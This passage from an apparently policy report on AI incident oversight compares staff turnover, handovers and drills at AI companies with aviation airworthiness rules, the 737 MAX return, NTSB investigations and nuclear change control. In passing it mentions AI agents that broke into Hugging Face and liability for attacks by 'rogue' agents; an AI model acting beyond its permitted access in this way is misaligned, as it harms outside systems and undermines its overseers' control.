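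Fear of lawsuits may do more to keep company staff quiet, because engineers who expect to be quoted in court will say as little as possible. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the breach, in a case the company calls meritless. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. In aviation, US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil damages suits but leaves victims free to gather their own evidence. Congress could adopt the same rule for AI incidents. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove that the company was careless, so an engineer who admitted a mistake would harm the company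 less.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Three people did the August inquiry, and the companies that need investigating can offer such people far more than a government salary. Arnold and Llerena would let the agency hire outside experts, as the NTSB does, and open inquiries only on clear triggers. Those triggers would have to be strict. Suppose the agency employs 30 investigators who each work 220 days a year, and a full inquiry takes five of them 60 working days:

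30 × 220 ÷ (5 × 60) = 22 inquiries a year

That would be enough for the most serious cases, but it is only half the number of incidents that METR documented at four companies in one report. The companies would still have to investigate the rest themselves, and the agency could check a random sample of their findings.

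## What is lost when staff leave or change teams?

Investigators can read an agent's logs months after an incident, but the logs don't record why an engineer dismissed an alarm or why a manager rejected the obvious fix. The operator loses those reasons when the people who remember them resign or move to another team. When the furniture retailer's on-call engineer and product manager both left in week 40, they took with them at least four pieces of knowledge that nobody had written down.

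| What they knew | At the retailer | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Why a constraint exists | Staff removed a line about loyal customers because it tripled late refunds | A newcomer adds the line again |
| Which alarms are false | Refunds jump every January, when people return Christmas presents | Staff switch off the refund tool in its busiest week |
| What the team tried and dropped | A filter for street names also blocked delivery questions | Someone spends two weeks building the same filter |
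| Whom to call | The supplier's night desk helps only registered contacts | The assistant leaks addresses until morning |

A removed rule is especially easy to forget, because a newcomer who reads the current prompt sees no trace of it. Newcomers can see the rules still in force but may not know why they were added. A new manager who doesn't know the reason for the $200 refund limit may raise it to $2,000, since most sofas cost more than $200.

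Such mistakes can happen even if nobody leaves. The Anthropic engineers who removed a workaround in August 2025 knew only part of what it did, so a note written from their knowledge would have left out the rest. A saved test of the original fault might have caught the hidden bug if it had covered enough models and batch sizes.

Knowledge can also stay inside a company without reaching the people who need it, as happened with OpenAI's early sighting of the agents' message board.

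### Departures and reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left that year and quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its head, Miles Brundage, left.

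Another OpenAI team, Preparedness, started work in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how the company moved the team's first leader to other work and his successor later stepped down. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

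*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face the same day. The timing was probably a coincidence, but anyone who raised a warning that week might have had to work out who was now responsible for handling it.

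Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026, according to Future Humanism (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit in September over safety concerns. Nolan (2026) also reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that former employees thought the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 people.

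David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After three and a half years there, he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

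These reports show that people with years of experience left, but they aren't enough to estimate the turnover rate, because reporters write about people who resign with a public complaint and rarely about those who leave quietly or stay.

### Measured turnover and the effect of growth

Fast hiring can make experience scarce even if few people leave. Suppose 100 people work at a company when an incident happens. Each year 20% of the staff leave and the headcount doubles. After one year, 80 of the original staff remain among 200 people, and after two years 64 remain among 400:

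(0.8 ÷ 2)² = 0.16

Only 64 of the 400 staff (16%) were there when the incident happened. If five people were picked at random for an on-call shift, there is about a 42% chance (0.84⁵) that none of them would have been there. Without growth, the share who were there would be 64%, and without departures it would be 25%, so growth lowers the share more than departures do. But growth is also easier to cope with, because the 64 people still work there and can answer questions, provided that someone knows who they are.

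Two firms have published figures close to those in the example. Zeki Data tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to count how many people were still at each company two years after joining. The last column below divides SignalFire's retention figure by two years of growth.

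| Company | Growth per year | Still there after two years | Share of staff present two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97% | 67% | 17% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 80% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 78% | 48% |

Anthropic has the smallest share of experienced staff because it has grown fastest, even though it keeps the largest share of its people. These are rough estimates. The growth rates are averages since 2022 and cover only technical staff. The retention figure for Anthropic covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

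The two firms' figures for OpenAI roughly agree. Zeki counted 5.7 hires for each leaver in 2025. With staff growth of 97%, that implies about 21% of staff leave each year. SignalFire's figure implies about 18%.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that half of Anthropic's employees have been there less than about nine months. This fits Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, which shows headcount rising from 1,929 in 2025 to 4,747 in 2026. At that rate the company doubles in about nine months, so half its staff would have joined within that time even if nobody had left.

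Neither Zeki nor SignalFire reports retention separately for safety teams, and company-wide figures don't count people who change teams. Moves inside a company can break up a team as thoroughly as departures. DeepMind reassigned most of the original group behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein shapes, within a year, and 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left the company. Former colleagues may not be free to help if they join a competitor, and 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

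### Evidence from software projects

Software researchers can measure one kind of knowledge loss by counting files whose main authors have left. Avelino, Passos and colleagues studied 133 popular GitHub projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). For each project, they estimated how many developers would have to leave before more than half of the files had no main author remaining. In 65% of the projects, the estimate was one or two developers.

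Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, examined Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecoms company Avaya. They found that simple estimates of this kind exaggerate the danger, but also that a project's knowledge loss could be more than three times its average. Successors for the departing developers reduced the expected loss by at most 15%.

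These results apply only partly to AI operators. Many GitHub contributors are volunteers who can leave without notice, while employees usually give some. But code remains readable after its author leaves, so a successor can work out much of what an old payment program does. The successor can't tell from a system prompt which harmful lines someone removed, or from a retrained classifier which earlier versions failed.

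### Moving people on purpose

In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from various teams. If nobody left the group in that time, half of its members had been there a month or less on launch day. The move still made sense because the transferred staff already knew the company's systems and their colleagues, while outside hires would have had to get to know both.

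The transfer also put more trained people in place before the June suspension, when Anthropic needed a new classifier quickly. The company has not published how many people moved or how long they stayed. If they return to their old teams, they take their knowledge of the reasons behind the safeguards with them, so a planned transfer needs a handover when it starts and another when it ends.

Anthropic also promised to have a team watching for jailbreak reports around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least five people working 40 hours each, even without allowing for holidays and illness. All five need to know which reports are likely to be false alarms.

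### Keeping the knowledge

The easiest countermeasure is to record a reason for every constraint, including the ones the team has removed. The retailer's entry might read: "Loyal customers get no special treatment, because a line about them tripled late refunds in week 23. Run the 300 refund cases before trying again." Whoever edits the prompt should see this note on the same screen, because few people will search for it elsewhere. The note also needs a review date. Otherwise old rules pile up because nobody dares to remove them, and staff start to ignore the important ones too.

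At least two people should be able to do every critical task. If each employee has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing the only person who can restore the old prompt is 36% over two years. With two people, the chance of losing both is 13%, but only if they decide independently. Colleagues often leave together. For example, John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. It therefore helps if the second person works on another team. It also helps if the two take turns doing the task, so that both stay in practice.

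A handover should end with a test. The retailer could give the new engineer a copy of the assistant and 15 minutes to switch off the refund tool, restore an earlier prompt and reach the supplier's night desk. The departing engineer would watch without helping, then write down whatever the new engineer didn't know. This is less demanding than the licensing and regular retesting of reactor operators or the recurrent training of pilots.

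Incident drills repeat the test for everyone else. At the company that doubles each year, a yearly drill would leave 60% of the staff untrained just before the next one, because they would have joined since the last. Drilling every three months would cut that to about 20%. A newcomer should sometimes lead the drill while the most experienced person sits out, since that person may be on holiday when a real incident happens.

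Operators should remove a departing staff member's access on the last day and replace any shared passwords and keys, but they first need to find out what runs under that person's account. If the daily test of the refund assistant uses the departing engineer's login, closing the account also stops the test, perhaps without anyone noticing. Dismissals are harder to prepare for. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. A company that cuts off access at once in such a case gets no handover and has only what those people had already recorded.

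Exit interviews are a last chance to ask departing staff which alarms they had stopped reading, which rule they would worry about losing and which safety concern never got an answer. Someone outside their chain of command should hold the interview, and each concern should get a named owner and a date for a reply. Robinson argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing problems "guarantees periodic failures". Managers should hear a criticism like that while the person making it can still help to act on it. But people who need a reference or own company shares may hold back, so it is better to ask current staff the same questions every year.

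### Can AI agents hold it instead?

An AI agent could read every postmortem, chat thread and prompt edit, and warn the retailer's new team member in week 41 that a similar line had caused the trouble in week 23. The agent wouldn't resign, and a company could run a copy on every shift. At Anthropic, interactive agents were already working six hours for every hour employees worked by August 2026 (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026).

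But an agent can't retrieve a reason that someone gave only over the phone. It may also present an outdated note as current, as in the maintenance example from Pan and colleagues. Checking its work takes time that operators may not have. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Relying on agents may also leave fewer people who know the system well. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and held 53 interviews in August 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Second Brain's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on the study, says mentoring declined as engineers took routine questions to Claude before asking colleagues. One engineer told Anthropic that "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These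 are impressions from engineers at one company, and the study did not test whether their skills had declined. Still, Anthropic now fills a smaller share of its technical posts with junior staff, who would once have learned from colleagues before they left.

An operator that relies on an agent's memory can lose that memory all at once. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived. A retailer whose response plan existed only inside a Fable 5 agent would have lost both the agent and the instructions for working without it. Staff should keep the notes in ordinary files that people can open, and hold some drills with the agent switched off. The agent can draft new entries, but a person should approve every change, especially changes to the reasons for the agent's own constraints.

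## How does aviation keep aircraft fit to fly?

An airliner can stay in service for 25 years or more. Most of the people who built, repaired and flew it move on during that time, so airlines can't rely on anyone remembering which part failed before or why a limit exists. They work from approved instructions, record every defect and repair, and have an authorised person sign off the work before the aircraft flies again. An aircraft with an overdue inspection may not carry passengers, even if nothing is wrong with it.

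### From the design to the individual aircraft

A regulator first approves the aircraft's design. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the EU it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturer must show that the aircraft can keep flying and land safely after any single failure, and after any combination of failures that isn't extremely improbable. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to land on one engine. Each aircraft built to the design gets its own airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the operator maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

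The maintenance programme sets a deadline for each task in flight hours, number of flights or calendar time, because some parts wear with time in the air, some with each take-off and landing, and some with age. Airlines adapt the manufacturer's task list and get the regulator's approval for their version.

After maintenance work, an authorised mechanic signs a release or an entry in the aircraft's log. Under US airline rules, the mechanic certifies by signing that the work followed the airline's manual, that no known condition makes the aircraft unfit to fly, and that the aircraft is safe to fly as far as this work is concerned. For the most critical tasks, a second person must inspect the work.

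A signed maintenance record doesn't prove that the test was done. Before a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Indonesian investigators concluded that the standard installation test would have revealed the error, but they could not confirm that anyone had done it properly.

### Compulsory corrections

When a design turns out to be unsafe in service, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive that identifies the affected aircraft, the danger, the required work and the deadline. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows, but an operator can ask the regulator to approve a different repair.

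On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dipped without a command from the pilots. EASA attributed the problem to a weakness that a software update had introduced in an onboard computer. A FlightGlobal article, linked in the specialist mailing list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, describes the update as protection against loss of control in flight.

EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November that required airlines to return the computer to its earlier standard before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. The rollback was quick partly because an approved earlier version already existed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive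 in July, after a public consultation, and clarified which newer computers airlines could install instead.

Manufacturers also send out service letters, which airlines don't have to act on. On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its mounting separated from a UPS MD-11 cargo plane during take-off in Louisville, and 15 people died. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported that Boeing had written to operators in 2011 about earlier failures of a bearing in the engine mounting and had judged that the failures did not endanger flight. UPS reviewed the letter and took no further action, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A mechanic at the company that maintained UPS's MD-11s told investigators he had never heard of the letter.

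Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the aircraft's original maker, McDonnell Douglas, had called failures of the same part a "safety of flight condition" in 1980. The reasons for this stronger warning may have been lost after McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, or Boeing's engineers may have disagreed with it.

The FAA grounded all MD-11s four days after the UPS crash (Bloomberg's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet’s Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe*, 2025). It later extended the grounding to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar engine mountings (AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*). In April 2026, Louisville's congressman, McGarvey (2026), urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. FedEx flew the first repaired MD-11 about two weeks later (Flying411, 2026).

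### Flying with something broken

Airlines can't cancel a flight for every minor fault, such as a failed reading light, so a minimum equipment list sets out which items may be out of order, for how long and under what limits. The FAA develops a master list for each aircraft type with the holder of the design approval, according to FAA's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991). Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master but not looser. The US rule quoted by Code7700 excludes from these lists any equipment that is essential for safety in all conditions, and anything that a directive requires to be working, unless the directive makes an exception.

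AviationHunt's *The Definitive Guide to the Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* sets out four repair categories. Bentley (2017) explains that, for the shorter repair deadlines, the count of days starts the day after someone finds the defect.

| Category | Time allowed | Deadline for a defect found on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set item by item, such as two flights | Depends on the item |
| B | 3 days | 4 June |
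| C | 10 days | 11 June |
| D | 120 days | 29 September |

Suppose that on 1 June one of an airliner's two air-conditioning units, which also pressurize the cabin, fails. The captain writes the defect in the log after landing. A mechanic finds the unit in category C of the airline's list, with the condition that the aircraft stays below 25,000 feet. She switches the unit off, secures it as the list instructs, labels the cockpit control and signs the entry with a deadline of 11 June. Flight planners then choose lower routes and add fuel, because jets burn more at low altitude.

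Every later crew reads the entry before departure and can refuse the aircraft. If the second unit fails on 5 June, the aircraft may not leave with passengers, because the list allowed the first defect only while the other unit worked. Once mechanics have replaced and tested both units, they sign a release and the altitude limit ends. If the first unit is still broken after 11 June, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the airline has permission for an extension, even if the aircraft has made 40 safe flights since the failure.

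### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to feel the same to pilots as the previous model, the 737 NG. The MAX's engines were larger and sat higher and further forward, which made the control column feel too light when the nose was unusually high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in that situation by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

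Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement. This left the fault in place while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on crews to react correctly under pressure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after flight data and wreckage pointed to a common cause. China and the EU had already done so.

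In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) listed seven problems that Boeing had to fix.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | Software compares two sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after pilots corrected it | It acts only once each time the nose rises too far |
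| Repeated commands could overpower the control column | A limit leaves pilots able to control the nose with the column alone |
| Crews struggled with several warnings at once | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only with an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX |
| A rare computer fault required a quick reaction from pilots | The two flight computers check each other's commands |
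| Nobody had caught the wrongly calibrated sensor | The repair shop's manual adds an independent final check, and mechanics test both sensors on each aircraft |

A wider safety analysis, not the crashes, revealed the sixth problem. The same analysis showed that some stabiliser wires ran too close together to meet FAA rules, so Boeing had to separate them. The FAA also decided that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew completes an emergency procedure, which is a stricter principle than the one behind its 2018 order.

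More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full time on the review and together spent over 60,000 hours on it. The agency handled every approval for the MCAS changes itself. Its staff did about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests, so most of the raw evidence still came from the manufacturer.

The FAA brought in two other groups to check the result. The first, a Technical Advisory Board, included specialists from NASA, the US Air Force and a transport research centre, as well as FAA experts who had not worked on the original approval. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the agency resolved every finding that the board said had to be resolved before the return to service. The second group, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU, tested the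 procedures and training with airline pilots of varied experience. The FAA simplified one emergency checklist as a result.

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed work before it could carry passengers. In the directive, the FAA (2020) estimated the labour and parts for each one.

| Work on each aircraft | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Install flight-control software | 1 | $85 |
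| Revise the flight manual | 1 | $85 |
| Install display software | 1 | $85 |
| Separate the stabiliser wires | Up to 79 | Up to $10,505 |
| Test both sensors | 10 | $850 |
| Total | Up to 92 | Up to $11,610 |

The aircraft then flew without passengers at or above 20,000 feet with the flaps up, the condition in which MCAS can act. The directive prescribed no special manoeuvres, so the flight could reveal a badly installed part but did little to test the new design. Mechanics had to fix any fault it revealed before the aircraft flew again. If MCAS later turns itself off because the sensors disagree, the aircraft can't depart again under the minimum equipment list until someone has repaired the fault.

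All US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the MAX. The FAA also reviewed each US airline's training programme and inspected every newly built MAX in person, according to FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions. EASA's *PAD 20-184* (2020) proposed adding coloured caps to the circuit breakers for the stick shaker, so that pilots could find the right breaker if a false warning would not stop. The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

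### What critics thought was missing

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed directive, 30 of which dealt with the number of sensors. The British Airline Pilots' Association, families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and others wanted at least three, so that the software could ignore one that disagreed with the rest. The FAA replied that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so turning MCAS off when the sensors disagree is enough. This is a good answer if the aircraft is safe without MCAS, and the FAA's test flights included MCAS failures.

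The FAA's answer on cockpit warnings was weaker. The air traffic controllers' union asked it to apply the current alerting rules to the cockpit changes, without the exceptions it had granted the MAX. The FAA replied that the older system had a good record on the 737 NG and that the directive dealt only with MCAS. But crews in both crashes had faced several confusing warnings at once, so how the cockpit presented warnings was relevant to the danger the FAA was correcting.

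Victims' families and others also asked for the underlying data, including Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS. The FAA refused because US law protects manufacturers' trade secrets, and argued that companies would share less if it published their data. The agency had released a summary of nearly 100 pages, which was enough for detailed comments but not for an independent check. Flying reported that the families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticized the FAA's review and what they saw as its close ties with Boeing.

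The review covered only the systems involved in the crashes. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. Bolts that should have held it in place were missing. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB*, investigators cited the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance" as a contributing factor.

### Investigating accidents

The NTSB is independent of both the FAA and the Department of Transportation. Its five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause of major accidents (NTSB (2024)). The board can recommend changes but cannot order them, so when it criticises the FAA's rules, it is not reviewing its own work.

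With about 400 employees, the NTSB handles some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 in other kinds of transport. It manages this by bringing in outsiders as "parties", usually the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the limits on their role:

- The FAA is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others for their technical expertise.
- Parties may not send lawyers or anyone who works on litigation.
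- They help to gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy.
- They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may propose findings, but the NTSB publishes those proposals.

Investigators need the manufacturer's help because it knows the aircraft best. But the manufacturer may be at fault, and it can still influence which facts investigators look for even if it is kept out of the analysis. The NTSB also depends on others at crash sites. An analysis by the news service InvestigateTV, cited in Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, found that over several years the NTSB left the on-scene work to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal crashes.

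An investigation usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, but the agency can issue urgent recommendations much sooner. It did so in March 2025, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington that January, killing 67 people. The transport secretary acted on the recommendations immediately. The full investigation ended about a year after the crash.

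### Reporting near misses

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington's Dulles Airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and crashed, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to that crash. The FAA pays for the system, which NASA has run since 1976.

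Pilots, mechanics, controllers and others can report their own mistakes to NASA. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation in the previous five years. The reporter must also prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

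Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroys the original. The system's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the system had never revealed a reporter's identity in its first million reports.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA credits the reports with helping to shape the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of flight.

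NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". It can't be inferred from the count of reports, which also rises when people become more willing to report. Mechanics sent only 260 of the February reports, against 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, so a worn bearing is less likely to appear in the system than a misheard instruction.

### Keeping pilots in practice

A pilot needs a type rating to fly a large airliner. This qualification covers a particular aircraft type and requires training on that type and a practical test. Standard US airline rules then require a captain to take a proficiency check at least once a year and, between checks, either another check or simulator training. The simulator lets crews practise for failures that most pilots never meet in service, such as an engine fire just after take-off.

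Pilots also need recent practice. Under the same rules, airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days. A pilot returning from four months of leave has to make three more in a simulator or under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule is based on the assumption that skill fades at about the same rate in everyone, so it grounds some pilots who are still competent, but nobody has to judge whether a colleague has become rusty.

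A type rating can cover several versions of an aircraft, and pilots can find the differences between them hard to notice. The 737 NG and the MAX share a rating, and before the crashes an NG pilot could move to the MAX after a short computer course. Airlines save money when a new model needs little retraining, so manufacturers have a reason to keep the differences small or play them down. The British pilots' association reminded the FAA of the 1989 crash at Kegworth in England, where the crew of a newer 737 shut down the wrong engine. That model had new engine instruments, but its pilots had not needed a new type rating.

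After the MAX review, pilots had to train for the new software on the ground and in a full flight simulator before the aircraft returned to service. The FAA also added MAX topics to their recurrent training.

### Accident rates and their causes

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold improvement.

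One year's accident figures are weak evidence of a trend. In 2025 the accident rate for commercial jets and turboprops fell, but the fatal accident rate rose, and there were eight fatal accidents (Broderick, in *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge*). If the true average were eight a year, chance alone would produce fewer than five or more than eleven in about one year in five. The Flight Safety Foundation, which counts differently, recorded a dozen fatal airliner accidents that year, with more than 400 deaths on board, according to Airways.

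Nobody can say how much of the long improvement in safety came from any one practice. Directives, reporting and recurrent training spread while manufacturers were building more reliable engines and adding systems that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Regulators applied the main rules to whole industries at once, so there is no similar group of airlines without them to compare against. The evidence is better for individual corrections. For example, with the new software, a single faulty sensor can no longer make MCAS push a MAX's nose down repeatedly.

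Aviation also does not learn from every accident. Authorities had released final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and for 41% of the fatal ones. Some investigations of the later accidents may have needed more time, but allowing two years for each would not explain the missing reports on accidents from 2020 to 2022. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) calls for faster publication, so that other operators can correct a fault before it causes another crash.

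## How do nuclear plants control changes, restarts and staffing?

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps giving off heat, so shutdown alone doesn't make it safe in the way that grounding makes a faulty aircraft safe. Some pumps, valves and power supplies must work even when the plant is producing no electricity. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant and keeps inspectors on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes safety standards that many countries build into their own rules, but it can't order a plant to shut down.

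### Operating limits with a deadline

Every US reactor licence has an attachment called the technical specifications, which sets limits for the plant and lists the equipment that has to work. The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC, if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that figure becomes the limit.

A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant can run safely. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a plant that doesn't meet such a condition to shut down or follow a remedy that its specifications allow. Safety systems have backups so that the plant can survive any single failure. When a backup is out of service, the plant loses that protection, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives staff a fixed time to act.

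Suppose a reactor at full power has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps if the grid fails. At 8:00 on Monday, diesel A fails to start in a routine test. Under the NRC's standard limits for Westinghouse reactors, staff then have these deadlines.

| Deadline | What staff must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday 9:00, then every 8 hours | Checked the power lines from the grid |
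| Tuesday 8:00 | Started diesel B, or shown that it doesn't have the same fault |
| Thursday 8:00 | Repaired diesel A |
| Thursday 14:00, if A is still broken | Stopped the nuclear reaction |
| Friday 20:00, if A is still broken | Cooled the reactor to 200°F (93°C) or below |

The time runs from when staff discover the fault. NRC's *Completion Times* sets out the same convention for casks of spent fuel. If diesel B fails too, staff have two hours to get one of the generators working before they must begin shutting down the plant. The plant and the NRC agreed on the deadline years earlier, so the shift manager doesn't have to weigh lost sales against safety during the fault.

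A little arithmetic shows why the deadline is short. If each diesel fails to start once in 40 tries, and the failures are independent, the chance that neither starts is:

1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

With diesel A out of service, the chance is 1/40, or 40 times higher. Three days in that condition add as much risk of losing all power as 117 ordinary days (3 × 39). Real diesels often share a design, a fuel supplier and a maintenance crew, so one fault may affect both, which is the reason for Tuesday's check. Some plants have persuaded the NRC to allow up to 14 days, partly because rushed mechanics make mistakes and partly because a shutdown carries its own risks.

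### Which changes a plant may make alone

Plants modify their equipment and procedures far too often for the NRC to approve every change. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes need approval. It took its present form in NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). Engineers first ask whether a modification affects what equipment is designed to do, how staff control it, or the analysis showing that it will work. If it affects none of these, the rule requires no further evaluation. If the change requires new technical specifications, the plant needs a licence amendment. Otherwise the engineers answer the eight questions in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, and if any answer is yes, the NRC must approve the change first.

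Suppose a plant wants to run a new 50-kilowatt cooler from diesel A's safety bus, the switchboard that supplies emergency equipment. The diesel's heaviest load would rise from 2,300 to 2,350 kilowatts, still below the 2,500 that the safety analysis allows. Staff can't avoid the questions by calling the job maintenance. The NRC rejected treating new loads on a safety bus that way, as Pietrangelo recorded for the nuclear industry in *Resolution Status of NRC Nov. 3 Comments on Draft NEI 96-07*.

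| Would the change do this? | Answer for the cooler |
|---|---|
| Make an accident more than minimally more frequent | No, a cooler can't start any accident in the analysis |
| Make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to fail | No, the diesel keeps 150 kilowatts in reserve |
| Make an accident's consequences more than minimally worse | No, the emergency pumps still get full power |
| Make an equipment failure's consequences more than minimally worse | No, the other bus can still cool the reactor |
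| Make a new type of accident possible | No |
| Let safety equipment fail with a new result | No, a short circuit could disable only one bus, which the analysis already assumes |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | No, the limits for the fuel, coolant system and containment stay the same |
| Depart from the method of analysis in the plant's safety report | No, the engineers used the usual load calculation |

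The plant may install this cooler without the NRC's approval. But if a designer adds a switch that automatically moves the cooler to diesel B's bus when A's bus fails, a short circuit in the cooler could disable one bus and then the other. The answer to the sixth question would then be yes, and the plant would need the NRC's approval even though the switch makes the cooler more reliable.

Industry guidance that the NRC accepted in 2000 treats a rise in accident frequency of less than 10% as minimal. Because engineers compare each change with the plant as already modified, small increases can build up. Ten changes that each made an accident 10% more frequent would make it about 2.6 times as frequent, although other limits, such as those on radiation doses, still apply. Small increases in risk can build up in the same way when an AI operator compares each constraint update only with the previous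 version.

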